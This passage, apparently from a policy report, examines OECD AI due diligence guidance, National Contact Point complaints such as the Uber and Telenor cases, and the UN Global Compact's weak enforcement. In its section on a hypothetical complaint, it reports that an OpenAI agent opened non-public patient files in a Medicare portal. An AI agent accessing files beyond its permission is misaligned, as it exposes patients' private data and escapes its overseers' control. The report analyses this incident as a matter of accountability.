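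Customers are in a much weaker position. The OECD concedes that companies may find it difficult or impossible to stop dealing with the few firms that make general-purpose AI or advanced chips. If a customer cannot leave, the OECD recommends that it record the problem internally, keep monitoring the supplier and reconsider if circumstances change. The customer may also be wise to explain publicly why it is staying. A bank that depends on one developer's model could do all of this without the developer changing anything.

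Buyers would have more influence if they acted together, as the UN Working Group suggested, but companies often worry that cooperating will break competition law. The OECD says that credible joint initiatives on responsible conduct typically do not break it, and advises companies to act openly and consult the competition authority if in doubt.

The other difficulty is that the OECD expects control points to already face audits, public reporting or regulation, but its examples of such rules all come from the European Union. Where regulators check developers less closely, customers have less reason to be reassured.

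### Why the guidance does not say which harms matter

The OECD does not tell companies which AI risks to put first. It calls this approach "risk-agnostic" and hopes it will keep the guidance from going out of date. There is a reasonable case for this, since a list drawn up in early 2026 could look old within a year or two, and a hospital, a chip maker and OpenAI face different risks.

OECD Watch, which represents civil society in the OECD's work on the Guidelines, spent two years pressing for a stronger text. It was disappointed that the final version did not identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment, and it wanted examples of harm to human rights, workers and competition. According to Petterson (2026), in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the trade unions' advisory committee at the OECD welcomed the guidance but regretted that it made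 no concrete recommendations on specific risks, such as violations of labour rights.

OECD Watch overstates its case a little. The guidance does list high-risk uses taken from the EU's AI Act and the Hiroshima code, including help with biological weapons, software that sorts CVs and predictive policing. Elsewhere the OECD mentions data centres that consume too much water in dry areas, welfare software that wrongly cuts off thousands of families and a chatbot that recommends self-harm. But these are examples, and the OECD does not specifically expect any company to look into them.

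The OECD's earlier guidance on minerals from conflict areas names abuses such as torture, forced labour and the worst forms of child labour, and recommends that buyers immediately suspend or end dealings with suppliers where they find a reasonable risk of these abuses. Its AI guidance has no equivalent. A developer could devote nearly all its effort to preventing terrorists from misusing its model and rank the conditions of its data labellers last, or do the reverse. Either would be compatible with the guidance if the developer could show a "credible prioritisation process", which is a test of how it decided and only indirectly of whether it decided well. This will also make it harder to bring a complaint.

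The risk-agnostic approach seems the wrong choice for harms that were already well documented by 2026, such as wrongful arrests and the treatment of data labellers. The OECD could have named those harms and left other risks unspecified.

OECD Watch also criticised the guidance for neglecting governments that use AI for repression. This is partly fair. The OECD advises companies to avoid helping to repress peaceful protest and to consider staying out of countries where they cannot respect human rights. But it mostly treats the problem as one of bad local laws, and says much less about a government that is itself the customer, as the US Defense Department was in its dispute with Anthropic. OECD Watch still considers the guidance useful because it covers consultation and remedy, which many other AI standards neglect.

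### Limits and take-up

Like the Guidelines, the AI guidance is voluntary. The OECD describes due diligence as "not a standard of perfection, but a standard of improvement", and does not expect companies to deal with every risk at once. It expects effort in proportion to a company's resources, so a start-up has more latitude than OpenAI or Google. It also warns companies not to treat the guidance as a blueprint for complying with the growing number of laws that require due diligence.

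The OECD regards consulting affected people as essential, but accepts that a very large company may not be able to do so for each of hundreds of AI systems. Such a company may consult more generally, and consulting on individual products may be practical only in some high-risk settings. A frontier developer could reasonably say that it cannot meet everyone its model affects, but it would have more difficulty explaining why it had met none of them.

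The OECD tries to persuade companies that responsible AI attracts investors and customers and avoids costly repairs later. This may well be true on average, but Cragg's objection about abuses that a company can profitably hide applies here too.

AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a notice from Australia's National Contact Point, announced an OECD online tool that would help companies understand AI risk and compare national frameworks with the guidance. It was due in the Guidelines' fiftieth anniversary week, 29 June to 3 July 2026. The OECD launched a new tool on 1 July, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global* (2026). But that tool compares 20 general policies on due diligence, and the description in the Croatian National Contact Point's *OECD Launches New Tool for Comparing Due Diligence Policies* (2026) does not mention AI. It is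 unclear whether the AI tool has also been launched. OECD Watch had hoped that online examples for particular risks and types of user would make up for some of what the guidance leaves out.

It is also unclear whether any frontier developer follows the guidance or publicly claims to. Companies do not sign up to it, and it has no reporting procedure of its own. The OECD runs a separate, voluntary reporting scheme for the Hiroshima code, and more than 50 companies have pledged to take part in the scheme, according to IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026). Companies describe their own practices, but they answer a common set of questions, and the OECD invites them to update their reports every year.

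## Complaints to National Contact Points

Anyone who thinks that a frontier developer has fallen short of the OECD Guidelines can complain to a National Contact Point (NCP). The OECD calls such a complaint a "specific instance". The OECD's AI guidance has no complaints procedure of its own, but complainants can cite it as evidence of what governments expect.

### How a complaint works

Any individual or organisation with an interest in the matter can file a complaint from any country, even if they are not victims themselves. In 2023, for example, two French members of parliament complained about the fashion retailer Shein.

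The company must operate "in or from" the NCP's country. The American NCP could therefore consider a complaint about OpenAI's role in the treatment of Kenyan data labellers, and the German NCP could consider one about how DeepSeek handles German users' data.

A complaint can go through five steps. The table gives figures for 2025 from the OECD, some of them calculated from its percentages.

| Step | What the NCP does | What NCPs did in 2025 |
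|---|---|---|
| 1. Coordination | Agrees with other NCPs on which should lead, if the case concerns more than one adherent | Chose the NCP of the company's home state in 10 of 15 closed cases where the harm arose in another adherent |
| 2. Initial assessment | Decides whether the issues deserve further examination | Accepted 30 of the 56 complaints they closed |
| 3. Good offices | Helps the two sides look for an agreement, usually through mediation | Mediated in about 12 of those 30 cases |
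| 4. Conclusion | Publishes a final statement, which may contain recommendations | Made recommendations in about 25 cases |
| 5. Follow-up | Checks what the company has done since | Reported on six earlier cases |

The final statement may also contain a determination, which is a finding on whether the company observed the Guidelines. Most NCPs do not issue determinations, and only seven have done so in cases closed in the past three years.

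Each government decides how to organise its own NCP. Twenty of the 52 NCPs sit within a single ministry, and four consist of outside experts. The network had 93 full-time staff in 2025, an average of fewer than two per NCP, and the smallest NCP had a tenth of one person's time. That year, three NCPs had not yet adopted any procedure for handling complaints.

### The record for 2025

NCPs received 120 complaints in 2025, more than twice the previous record of 58, set in 2020. Individuals filed 71 per cent of them, up from 23 per cent in 2024, while NGOs and trade unions filed about as many as usual. The OECD thinks NCPs' publicity efforts may explain part of the increase. Chatbots may also explain some of it, since NCPs said they wanted training in handling AI-generated complaints. The OECD does not say how many of these there were.

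Complaints from individuals are also the least likely to pass the initial assessment. Of the complaints they closed in 2025, NCPs accepted 86 per cent of those from NGOs, 63 per cent of those from trade unions and 39 per cent of those from individuals. According to the OECD, individuals may find it difficult to build a viable case and may not understand what NCPs can deal with. The record number of complaints is therefore a poor guide to how much NCPs achieve.

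The OECD reports seven agreements in 2025. This total seems right, because the OECD also says that the seven determinations made up 30 per cent of the cases without agreement, which implies 23 such cases out of 30. Only 25 per cent of cases with mediation led to an agreement, which would be three if NCPs mediated in 12 cases. The other four agreements presumably came about without formal mediation, for example through direct talks that an NCP had encouraged.

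The share of mediated cases that led to agreement fell from 73 per cent in 2023 to 57 per cent in 2024 and 25 per cent in 2025. One or two cases can change these percentages a great deal. NCPs also persuaded more companies to accept mediation in 2025, and companies that need persuading are probably less willing to settle.

All seven determinations went against the company, but this is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem. NCPs usually issue a determination only after a company has refused to take part or talks have failed, and by then the initial assessment has removed the weakest complaints.

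In six cases, NCPs reported on whether companies had followed their recommendations. In two, the company had done everything the NCP recommended, and in another two it had done nothing. In the other two, the NCP recorded the parties' views without reaching a conclusion. Sixteen of the cases that ended in 2024 included plans for follow-up, so NCPs probably do not do all the checks they promise.

The average case took 29 months from start to finish, compared with an indicative timeframe of 12 to 14 months. The average was six months shorter than in 2024, but two cases took more than five and a half years.

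### How often complainants get a remedy

An agreement or a critical finding may still leave the people harmed no better off. *Remedy Remains Rare* (2015), by OECD Watch, the civil society network that criticised the AI guidance, examined 250 complaints from the procedure's first 15 years. Only three, about 1 per cent, improved conditions for the victims, according to *OECD watchdog calls for reform of failing complaint system* by SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that often files complaints itself. Another 13 per cent had some beneficial result, such as a better company policy.

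Two of the 12 complaints by NGOs and communities that ended in 2018 led to some remedy, according to OECD Watch's *Report finds only two OECD Natl. Contact Point cases brought by NGOs* (2019). That is 17 per cent, close to the 14 per cent of complaints that brought any benefit in the earlier count. For 2024, OECD Watch's *State of Remedy 2024* reported three agreements through NCPs and a fourth that the parties reached outside the procedure. It also found that only a small minority of NCPs supported meaningful outcomes, while most offered companies and campaigners no real incentive to take part.

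OECD Watch's *State of Remedy 2025* (2026) concludes that many complaints have contributed to remedy or changed how companies behave, but that NCPs differ greatly and governments need to pass binding rules. OECD Watch campaigns for such rules, so it has reason to emphasise the procedure's failures, but the OECD's own follow-up figures are also unfavourable.

### Uber and its drivers

The Dutch case against Uber is the most relevant to AI so far, because it partly concerned software that could stop people from working. The International Alliance of App-Based Transport Workers (IAATW), a federation of more than twenty drivers' organisations, complained in April 2021 about Uber's conduct in seven countries, including India, Nigeria and the United Kingdom.

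Uber's headquarters are in San Francisco, but the Dutch NCP took the lead after consulting its counterparts in Costa Rica, Britain and the United States. According to the OECD, it did so because a Dutch Uber company signs the contracts with drivers in several of the countries and Uber had chosen the Netherlands as the place to arbitrate disputes about those contracts. A company's legal structure can therefore affect which NCP examines its conduct.

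Both sides accepted the NCP's offer of help but could not agree on the terms for mediation. The federation's president blamed Uber in IAATW's *Landmark Statement by the Dutch Government Recommends Uber Address Issues with Wages* (2025), saying that the company had not agreed to take part in mediation and had instead signed secret contracts with other unions.

The NCP then examined the complaint itself and issued its critical findings in May 2025. It saw a significant risk that drivers earned less than a living wage, and said that Uber had not done enough to involve drivers and their representatives in decisions that affected them. It also found that Uber's practices for deactivating drivers' accounts fell short on transparency, non-discrimination and the right to complain. The NCP considered these shortcomings particularly serious because of the risks of algorithmic decisions and the drivers'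 allegations of racial bias.

The NCP did not have to decide whether the drivers were employees, because the Guidelines expect due diligence for workers whatever their contract says. Van der Neut, a labour lawyer at the University of Amsterdam, highlights this in *Due Diligence and the Solo Self-Employed* (2025), along with the NCP's treatment of AI decisions as a matter of international human rights. He also points out that the NCP judged Uber's past conduct by the 2011 edition of the Guidelines and used the 2023 edition only for its recommendations. NCPs will probably treat AI developers the same way, so the 2026 guidance is unlikely to matter much in a complaint about a model released in 2022.

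Binding law dealt with part of the same problem more forcefully. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts without any human involvement, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection authority. CNIL had received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to a report on Euronext, Uber denied ever automating permanent deactivations and called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

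The fine was also slow to come, since the complaint behind it dated from 2020, but an €825 million fine is much harder to ignore than a recommendation. The NCP's procedure had wider reach, because the data protection case was about drivers in Europe, while the NCP also considered drivers in Costa Rica, Nigeria and South Africa. IAATW then took the NCP's recommendations to the International Labour Organization, which was about to discuss a binding convention on platform work.

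### Telenor's exit from Myanmar

After a military coup in Myanmar in 2021, the Norwegian telephone company Telenor decided to sell its business there to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company. That July, SOMO complained to the Norwegian NCP on behalf of 474 civil society organisations in Myanmar. It argued that Telenor had not done enough due diligence on the sale, had not consulted the people affected and had disclosed too little. SOMO also noted that M1's owners had a history of doing business in authoritarian countries. Telenor's customers had reason to worry, because a telephone company's records can show the authorities whom someone has called and where they have been.

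In mediation, the two sides agreed to an independent study of Myanmar's information and communications sector and to explore a scheme to help people in Myanmar with digital security. They later disagreed, particularly over the scheme, and cancelled a follow-up session. In December 2025 the NCP found that Telenor had not carried out enough continuing human rights due diligence and should take an active part in remedy. It recommended that the company keep working on the scheme, including by helping to pay for it.

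AI developers also hold sensitive records of their users, often including health worries and political opinions. A developer that sold its business in a repressive country, or sold itself to a less scrupulous owner, could expose those records in much the same way. On the Norwegian NCP's reasoning, the developer's responsibility would not end with the sale.

The case is only a modestly encouraging precedent. The Norwegian state owns a majority of Telenor, which probably makes the company more sensitive to criticism from a Norwegian government office than OpenAI would be. More than four years after the complaint, the digital security scheme was still under discussion.

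### When a company refuses to take part

NCPs cannot force a company to attend mediation, hand over documents or pay compensation. In 2025, 39 per cent of the cases that ended without agreement did so because the company refused to take part in mediation, down from 64 per cent in 2023.

An NCP can continue with a complaint if the company refuses to take part. The Ireland NCP, for example, has draft procedures that let it examine the facts if mediation fails or one side refuses it. The NCP can then publish its findings and recommend changes, and it may be able to say whether the company observed the Guidelines. But some NCPs go no further than mediation, according to *NCP Complaint Pathfinder*, Accountability Console's guide for people considering a complaint. A company can refuse mediation at these NCPs without facing an examination of the facts.

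In 2015 OECD Watch asked NCPs to issue a determination whenever a company refused to engage. NCPs have since moved partway towards this, issuing determinations in 30 per cent of cases without agreement in 2025, up from 12 per cent in 2024.

Governments can also attach consequences to a refusal. In 2015 the Canadian NCP said that the mining company China Gold's failure to respond to a complaint about its mine in Tibet would count against it if it asked for some kinds of government trade support. Few NCPs can do this. In 2025 only 17 per cent told the officials who decide on such support how companies had behaved in complaints. The OECD puts the figure at about a quarter when it excludes NCPs that have never received a complaint.

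Losing trade support would probably not worry OpenAI or Google much, but losing public contracts might. If a government counted a refusal to engage with its NCP against a bidder, the NCP would have considerable influence over developers that want to sell to hospitals, schools and ministries. OECD Watch's *50 years of the OECD Guidelines* (2026) says that companies can walk away from NCPs "without consequence", which is slightly too strong but close to the truth for the largest developers.

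### No known complaint about a frontier model

There is no known complaint to an NCP about a frontier developer's AI models. Several American technology companies run their European business from Dublin, but neither of the Ireland NCP's two active cases concerns an AI developer. In 2025 there were only 13 complaints in the information and communication sector, which includes social media and AI companies, though that was nearly twice the historical average.

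The public record of complaints to National Contact Points (NCPs) is incomplete, so conclusions drawn from it are uncertain. Only 25 of 51 NCPs keep a permanent public record of every complaint, and only three refuse to let companies remain anonymous, according to OECD Watch's *NCP Evaluations*.

The nearest case involves Meta, but it is about Facebook. In December 2021, 16 Rohingya people complained to the Irish NCP that the Burmese military and others had used Facebook to incite violence against the Rohingya in 2017. They chose Ireland because Meta's Irish subsidiary ran Facebook outside the United States and Canada. During the initial assessment, the NCPs decided that the American NCP should lead, with the Irish NCP in support. *An NGO & a social media company*, the case's entry in the OECD's database, does not name Meta, but OECD Watch does. The database could also list a complaint about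 a chatbot without naming the company.

### A hypothetical complaint about the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision, opened non-public files in a Medicare portal. As a hypothetical example, an Australian privacy group complains to Australia's NCP about this incident in January 2027. The assumptions are that the portal belonged to Australia's public health insurance scheme, that OpenAI was running the agent itself and that some of the files identified patients.

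The NCP would probably accept the complaint. At the initial assessment, an NCP considers, among other things, whether the complainant has a real interest in the matter and whether the issue is material, substantiated and linked to the company's activities. A privacy group could show an interest without finding a patient whose file the agent had opened. The link would be clear if OpenAI was running the agent. The complaint could rely on the Guidelines' chapters on human rights and technology.

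Evidence would be the complaint's weak point, because OpenAI and the Australian government would hold the logs and the privacy group would have to rely heavily on public statements about the incident. In 2015 OECD Watch complained that NCPs often demanded burdensome amounts of evidence even at an early stage. If Australia's privacy regulator were already investigating, the NCP could take that into account, but under the Guidelines it should not reject the complaint for that reason alone. In 2025 NCPs accepted 12 of the 14 NGO complaints that they closed. A patient who filed the same complaint alone would be less likely to have it accepted.

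The American NCP would probably lead the case, with the Australian NCP in support. Australia could claim it because the files, the patients and the government agency were all there, but OpenAI decides in San Francisco which agents to run and with what safeguards. The OECD explains that NCPs often prefer the company's home state because they hope to change company policy at headquarters. The Facebook complaint moved to the United States, and two-thirds of comparable cases in 2025 went to the home state's NCP.

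Which NCP handles the case could decide its outcome. Australia's procedure allows an independent examiner to determine whether a company met the Guidelines, whereas the American NCP has traditionally not issued such determinations. If the privacy group files in Australia, its complaint might still be handled by the American NCP, which would not determine whether OpenAI had breached the Guidelines.

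The most likely result of such a complaint is a final statement with recommendations but no agreement. In 2025 about a quarter of the cases NCPs accepted led to an agreement, while more than four-fifths ended with recommendations. The NCP might recommend that OpenAI restrict what its agents can access, tell the patients concerned and give governments a quick way to report intrusions. OpenAI could agree to some of this in mediation, particularly if it wanted to settle before its stock market listing.

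On the OECD's indicative timetable, the case would end in early 2028. At the 2025 average duration it would end in June 2029, and if it took as long as the Telenor case, in 2031. OpenAI would almost certainly have replaced the model several times by then, so the complaint would do little about the agent that opened the files, but it could change how OpenAI tests and supervises later agents.

A patient who wanted compensation or a quick order to delete the files would do better to start with the privacy regulator or a lawyer.

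### The case for complaining anyway

The procedure is cheap compared with a lawsuit. A complainant also does not have to show that anyone broke the law, which matters in AI because the law often lags behind what systems can do. A complaint about a chatbot that encouraged self-harm could succeed at an NCP in a country with no statute on chatbots.

Publicity is the most obvious source of pressure. Van der Neut notes that it comes at the beginning and end of a case and again when the NCP reviews the company's progress. But according to OECD Watch, only seven of 51 NCPs let complainants publish their complaint and speak freely about each stage, so a group may have to limit its public campaign to use the procedure. Van der Neut also thinks a finding could influence the audits that investors use to judge companies' social and environmental conduct, help campaigners negotiate with the company, and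 support a claim in a civil court.

Some companies do change, though often late. In 2022 the British NCP found that Bonsucro, which certifies sustainable sugar, had readmitted a Thai company without adequate due diligence on alleged abuses in Cambodia. The parties resumed talks in January 2025, after the NCP contacted them to check on progress, and later agreed on the underlying issues, almost six years after the complaint. In Ireland, a complainant withdrew a case against the shopping platform Temu after the two sides reached an agreement outside the procedure, according to the Irish NCP's *Final Statement*. It is difficult to know how much the NCPs contributed to either agreement. The Shein case also coincided with a new sustainability policy at the company.

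The strongest argument for the procedure is that it reaches countries that have never signed up to the Guidelines. Since 2000, NCPs have handled cases about events in more than 110 countries and territories. The complaints they received in 2025 concerned 56 countries, 24 of which were not adherents. Courts are often reluctant to hear claims about harm abroad. A data labeller in Kenya or a user in India has no NCP at home, but could file a complaint about an American developer with the US NCP in Washington.

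Five of the ten frontier developers are American, so the American NCP would probably receive many of the complaints about frontier AI. It received 16 per cent of all complaints over the past three years, more than any other NCP, and had between two and three full-time staff in 2025.

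## The UN Global Compact's membership and reporting

The UN Global Compact applies only to companies that join it, and its office does not examine them. A National Contact Point, by contrast, can examine a company that never agreed to follow the OECD Guidelines. The Compact's designers thought that companies would improve if they made a public promise, reported on it every year and learned from others that had done the same.

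Joining is easy. The company sends the chief executive's letter and pays an annual fee, which was at most $20,000 according to *Public-Private Governance Initiatives and Corporate Responses to Stakeholder Complaints* (Thrall, 2021). The Compact turns away tobacco manufacturers, companies under UN sanctions and makers of landmines or cluster bombs, but none of the grounds for exclusion in its *Non-business application handbook* concerns AI.

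### The ten principles

The principles come from four UN texts: the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the International Labour Organization's 1998 declaration on rights at work, the Rio Declaration on the environment and the Convention against Corruption.

| Group | What members commit to | Example for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights (1–2) | Support and respect human rights, and avoid complicity in abuses | Refusing to sell a model to a police force that persecutes journalists |
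| Labour (3–6) | Respect union rights, and help to end forced labour, child labour and discrimination at work | Checking how a contractor treats its data labellers |
| Environment (7–9) | Take a precautionary approach, promote environmental responsibility and spread cleaner technology | Limiting the water that a data centre uses in a dry area |
| Corruption (10) | Work against corruption, including bribery and extortion | Winning government contracts without paying officials |

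Principle 1 goes further than the UNGPs because members promise to support human rights as well as respect them. But the Compact does not specify how much support is enough.

Principle 7 is the only one that mentions precaution. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Many people would like AI developers to accept the same rule, but Principle 7 applies it only to the environment, so it would give a member reason to act early on a data centre that might dry up a river but not on a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

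### Reporting and expulsion

The annual report is called a Communication on Progress. The UN Global Compact's *Communication on Progress 2026 Step-by-Step Submission Guide* requires the chief executive to sign a statement of continued support, and the company to fill in an online questionnaire, upload a sustainability report, or do both. The 2026 submission period ran from 1 April to 31 July. On 1 August the Compact began labelling companies that had missed the deadline as "non-communicating", and on 1 January 2027 it will remove any that have still not reported by then.

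The questionnaire covers governance, human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and the Compact does not score or rank the answers, according to the UN Global Compact's *Communication on Progress Questionnaire*. Some topics are compulsory, and a company may add up to six human rights and labour topics that it considers important. If it says that water is important, it has to answer questions about the river basins where it operates, and the answers could be revealing for a developer with large data centres. A company that uploads a sustainability report instead can avoid these questions and largely decide how much to write about AI.

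The UN Global Compact does not check whether participants' reports are true. Its *Integrity Measures Policy* states that it does not have "the mandate or resources, to monitor or measure participants' performance".

The UN Global Compact says it has more than 23,000 companies in over 160 countries and received nearly 15,000 reports in 2024. New members do not report until the year after they join, and the two figures may not refer to the same date, so the gap does not mean that 8,000 companies broke the rules. In 2010 the Compact set a goal of 20,000 participants within a decade. It had about half that many companies in April 2020 but has since passed the target.

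The Compact has often expelled companies for not reporting. It had removed 1,005 companies by 6 October 2009, according to Ecotextile News' *1,000 companies delisted by UN Global Compact since 2008*, and removed another 657 in 2014, according to Sustainable Brands' *UN Global Compact Expels 657 Companies in 2014*. The rules have since become stricter. Before 2009 a company could go four years after joining without filing a report, but one that joined in 2026 and never reported would be removed on 1 January 2028 if the current timetable continues.

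Failing to report is the easiest ground for expulsion to prove, but the Compact can also remove a company for persistently misusing the UN's name, lying in its application or ignoring a complaint. As a last resort, it can expel a company for systematic or egregious abuse of the principles, but only if the company has admitted the abuse or a court or other competent body has found it guilty.

Suppose a member developer's AI agent opened patients' files and a patients' group complained to the Compact. Unless the complaint was plainly frivolous, the office would ask the developer to reply to the group in writing. A developer that did not respond within two months could be labeled "non-communicating", and after a year of silence the Compact would remove the developer. If the developer did reply, even to deny everything, the office could offer to help settle the matter or tell the group about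 the OECD complaints procedure, but it would make no finding of its own. The policy also asks both sides to say nothing in public until they resolve the matter or someone proves or admits the abuse. A group that relies mainly on publicity would usually do better to go to a National Contact Point.

### A learning network or a borrowed reputation

Ruggie, one of the Compact's designers, said in 2002 that critics were judging it as regulation, which it was never meant to be. Its core was a "learning forum", where companies would submit examples of what they had done, and the UN, unions, campaigners and other companies would discuss them and agree on what good practice was. The Compact would then publish the results, and good practices would "drive out bad ones". Georg Kell, the Compact's first director, said in 2010 that he had deliberately kept the barrier to entry low so that companies with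 serious problems could join and learn.

Critics say the Compact lets companies use the UN's good name to cover poor conduct, which they call "bluewashing" after the colour of the UN flag. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks allegations against companies, has in its collection an article that calls the chemical company Bayer's use of the Compact a classic case. In 2007 Daniel Mittler of Greenpeace said that the UN should set binding standards and make sure companies followed them.

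Both views could be right about different companies. A small manufacturer that has never thought about human rights may learn a lot from the Compact's courses and meetings, while a large one with its own human rights lawyers probably gains more from using the logo. But the two views lead to different predictions. If companies learn from membership, members should improve more than comparable non-members, even though nobody checks on them.

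### What happens to companies after they join

Companies choose whether to join the Compact, so comparing members with non-members is not enough to measure its effect. Companies that already care about human rights may be more likely to join, which would make the Compact look effective even if it did nothing. Companies facing criticism may also join for protection, which would make it look harmful. *The Logic of Transnational Action*, by Bennie, Bernhagen and Mitchell, treats joining as a political decision that depends partly on a company's audience in its home country, so members and non-members may also tend to come from different countries.

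This problem weakens the most favourable early study. *The Private Provision of Public Goods* (Bernhagen and Mitchell, 2010) compared members and non-members among the world's 2,000 largest companies. Members were more likely to have a human rights policy and to appear on a list of the 100 "most sustainable" corporations. But a policy is easy to write, and companies that already had one may have found it easier to join. A study of the 100 largest companies on the Johannesburg stock exchange in 2009 found that membership made no difference to human rights due diligence.

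Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*, made a more serious attempt to address the problem. They followed 2,950 American companies from 2000 to 2010, using ratings that investors buy. The raters gave each company points for "strengths", such as a recycling programme or a human rights policy, and for "concerns", such as hazardous waste or a major labour controversy. Berliner and Prakash regarded the strengths as mostly easy to achieve and the concerns as a better guide to real conduct. Earlier research supported this view, at least on the environment, where only the concerns had tracked actual pollution.

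Berliner and Prakash compared how each member's ratings changed after it joined with how other companies' ratings changed over the same years. On average, membership added about one strength and half a concern to a company's ratings. Members were therefore doing more of the visible good things while their records on the costly ones got worse. Berliner and Prakash concluded that members were benefiting from the UN's goodwill without making expensive changes.

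The result is somewhat uncertain. Only 42 of the 2,950 companies were members, and 83 per cent of the sample had no concerns, so a few large companies could have strongly influenced it. Members had more strengths and more concerns than other companies before joining. A company that joined because it saw a scandal coming would have gained concerns anyway.

Berliner and Prakash tested for several such problems. When they matched each member with five companies of similar size and profit in the same broad sector, the increase in concerns was about half as large. They also tried to isolate the effect of joining by using the number of companies in the same industry that had already joined. That made the increase about five times as large, which is hard to believe. The method may have picked up something else, such as growing criticism of whole industries, which could both push companies to join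 and add to their concerns.

The study gives good reason to doubt that the Compact, in its first decade, improved the conduct of large American companies, but it is weaker evidence that joining made their conduct worse. It also predates the current reporting rules.

Companies' commitment also seems to depend on where they are based. Lim and Tsutsui (2011), in *Globalization and commitment in corporate social responsibility*, studied the Compact and the Global Reporting Initiative, which sets standards for sustainability reports. Their data covered 99 countries, according to the University of Michigan's *Many companies fall short of social responsibility promises*. Pressure from international campaign groups led companies in developing countries to make substantive commitments, but those in rich countries made mostly ceremonial ones. Lim and Tsutsui thought that companies in rich countries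 had the means to do more but lacked the will, particularly where governments favoured free markets. However, they compared countries, not individual companies, and they counted reporting to these bodies as a sign of substance, although a company can report in detail and still treat its workers badly.

This finding is discouraging for anyone who hopes the Compact will change frontier developers, because half of the ten are American. Gaskell's *Do companies follow through on CSR promises?* describes a University of Michigan study that is also discouraging. It found that privately held members were generally more likely to keep their promises than listed ones, probably because of market pressure, and several developers have just listed or are preparing to.

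Thrall's study is more favourable. He looked at whether companies publicly answered accusations from campaigners, unions and other groups, because he thought earlier researchers had measured things that were either too easy, such as writing a policy, or too hard to change quickly, such as conditions at thousands of suppliers. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asks companies to respond to such accusations and publishes the replies. Thrall examined 1,515 requests made between 2004 and 2018 to companies among the world's 2,000 largest.

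Companies replied to accusations 78 per cent of the time. By Thrall's most cautious estimate, members were 14.6 percentage points more likely to reply than non-members, with a margin of error from about 5 to 24 points. The estimate compares the same company before and after joining, which accounts for differences between companies that stay constant. Members were also more likely than non-members to reply when one report accused several companies of the same thing, so the difference is not explained by members facing accusations that are easier to answer. Thrall did not claim that joining caused companies to reply, because something else, such as a new chief executive, could have led to both.

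Replying to criticism can lead a company to change what it does. In 2005 the jeweller Tiffany answered a complaint about gems from Burma by pointing out that importing them was legal. Campaigners noticed, and two days later the company said it would stop. But a reply may also be a polite denial. Thrall explains his result by saying that members can cite the UN's approval when they answer, which makes answering less risky. He sees this as evidence against bluewashing, but a critic could reasonably say that citing the UN's approval in this way is bluewashing. GCM Resources, for example, cited its support for the Compact's principles when it defended a coal project in Bangladesh.

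Thrall is probably right, and so are Berliner and Prakash. Companies that join the Compact seem to become a little more willing to talk about their conduct, but there is little sign that they change the parts of it that cost the most.

### The Compact and frontier developers

The Compact publishes a profile of each participant with its status and most of its reports, so anyone can check whether a developer belongs. A parent company's membership covers its subsidiaries. Alphabet could therefore bring in Google DeepMind, SpaceX could bring in xAI, and Alibaba could bring in its cloud business, without the subsidiaries signing their own letters.

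Membership would publicly commit a developer to principles that apply to its data labellers and government customers, and critics could cite that commitment alongside its other promises. It would not require the developer to publish anything about dangerous capabilities or to test a model before release. The fee, about $20,000 a year, is too small to deter any frontier AI developer.

The Compact's own work on AI is mainly educational. Its *Responsible AI Navigator* collects free courses and guidance for companies that develop, buy or use AI, including the OECD's due diligence guidance and the papers of the UN's B-Tech project. The Navigator also features a March 2026 report by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO. Nearly 90 per cent of the companies surveyed had not committed to any named framework for governing AI, and only 13 per cent had a policy to ensure human oversight of AI systems.

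The UN Global Compact's *Digital and Emerging Technologies and Human Rights* covers the rights that technology can affect. For example, it discusses autonomous weapons and police use of facial recognition in relation to the right to life. It also warns that competition in the AI industry may compromise safety. Much of its advice concerns particular groups. For instance, it recommends testing AI systems for bias against women and keeping migrants' data out of surveillance.

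This material should help a bank or a hospital that is starting to use AI. Frontier developers have less to learn from it about their own models, but they could learn about consulting affected people and providing remedy from other members, such as mining and clothing companies, which have decades of experience with both, some of it bad. AI is not among the stated priorities for the Compact's joint projects from 2026 to 2030, which are climate and nature, decent work and living wages, gender equality, and sustainable finance.

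## Whether human rights soft law changes what companies do

Studies of the Global Compact disagreed partly because they measured different things, and research on the UNGPs and the OECD Guidelines has the same problem. Researchers can measure a company's stated policy, its due diligence, its later conduct, or the effects on people. For a frontier developer, these might be a published promise to respect privacy, an assessment of privacy risks before a launch, a decision to leave medical records out of the training data, and fewer patients having their records leaked.

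Each of these is harder to observe than the one before, and a company can do well on the first two without changing much else. Most of the evidence on the UNGPs concerns policies and processes, because companies publish those. The best evidence on conduct and outcomes comes from clothing and shoe factories. It mostly concerns companies' own codes for their suppliers, which are older than the UNGPs but rest on the same idea.

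### Scores for policies and processes

Since 2017, the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark has scored large companies on how far they follow the UNGPs. The World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA), a non-profit organisation, runs it. Its researchers read what each company has published, send the company a draft score and take account of its comments. The companies come from farming and food, clothing, mining and energy, electronics, and car making.

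In 2018, 40 per cent of the 101 companies scored zero on every due diligence indicator. In 2019, when WBA assessed about twice as many companies, 49 per cent did. In the fifth round, which began in 2022, the figure was 36 per cent according to Business Fights Poverty, a network that promotes business involvement in development. These figures do not show a trend, because the companies and industries changed from round to round.

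The World Benchmarking Alliance's *The state of play on business and human rights* (2024) avoids this problem by comparing each company's first and latest assessments between 2018 and 2023. It covers 244 companies and uses only the 96 requirements that stayed much the same.

| Area | Share of requirements met at the latest assessment | Change since the first assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Policy commitments | 38% | +6 points |
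| Board-level accountability | 21% | +7 points |
| Management systems and culture | 30% | +7 points |
| Due diligence | About 25% | +4 points |
| Remedy and complaints channels | 28% | +6 points |
| Practices on the industry's main risks | 15% | +4 points |

About two-thirds of the companies had improved, most of them slightly, and the rest had stayed the same or got worse. At this rate, the average company would need most of a century to meet every due diligence requirement.

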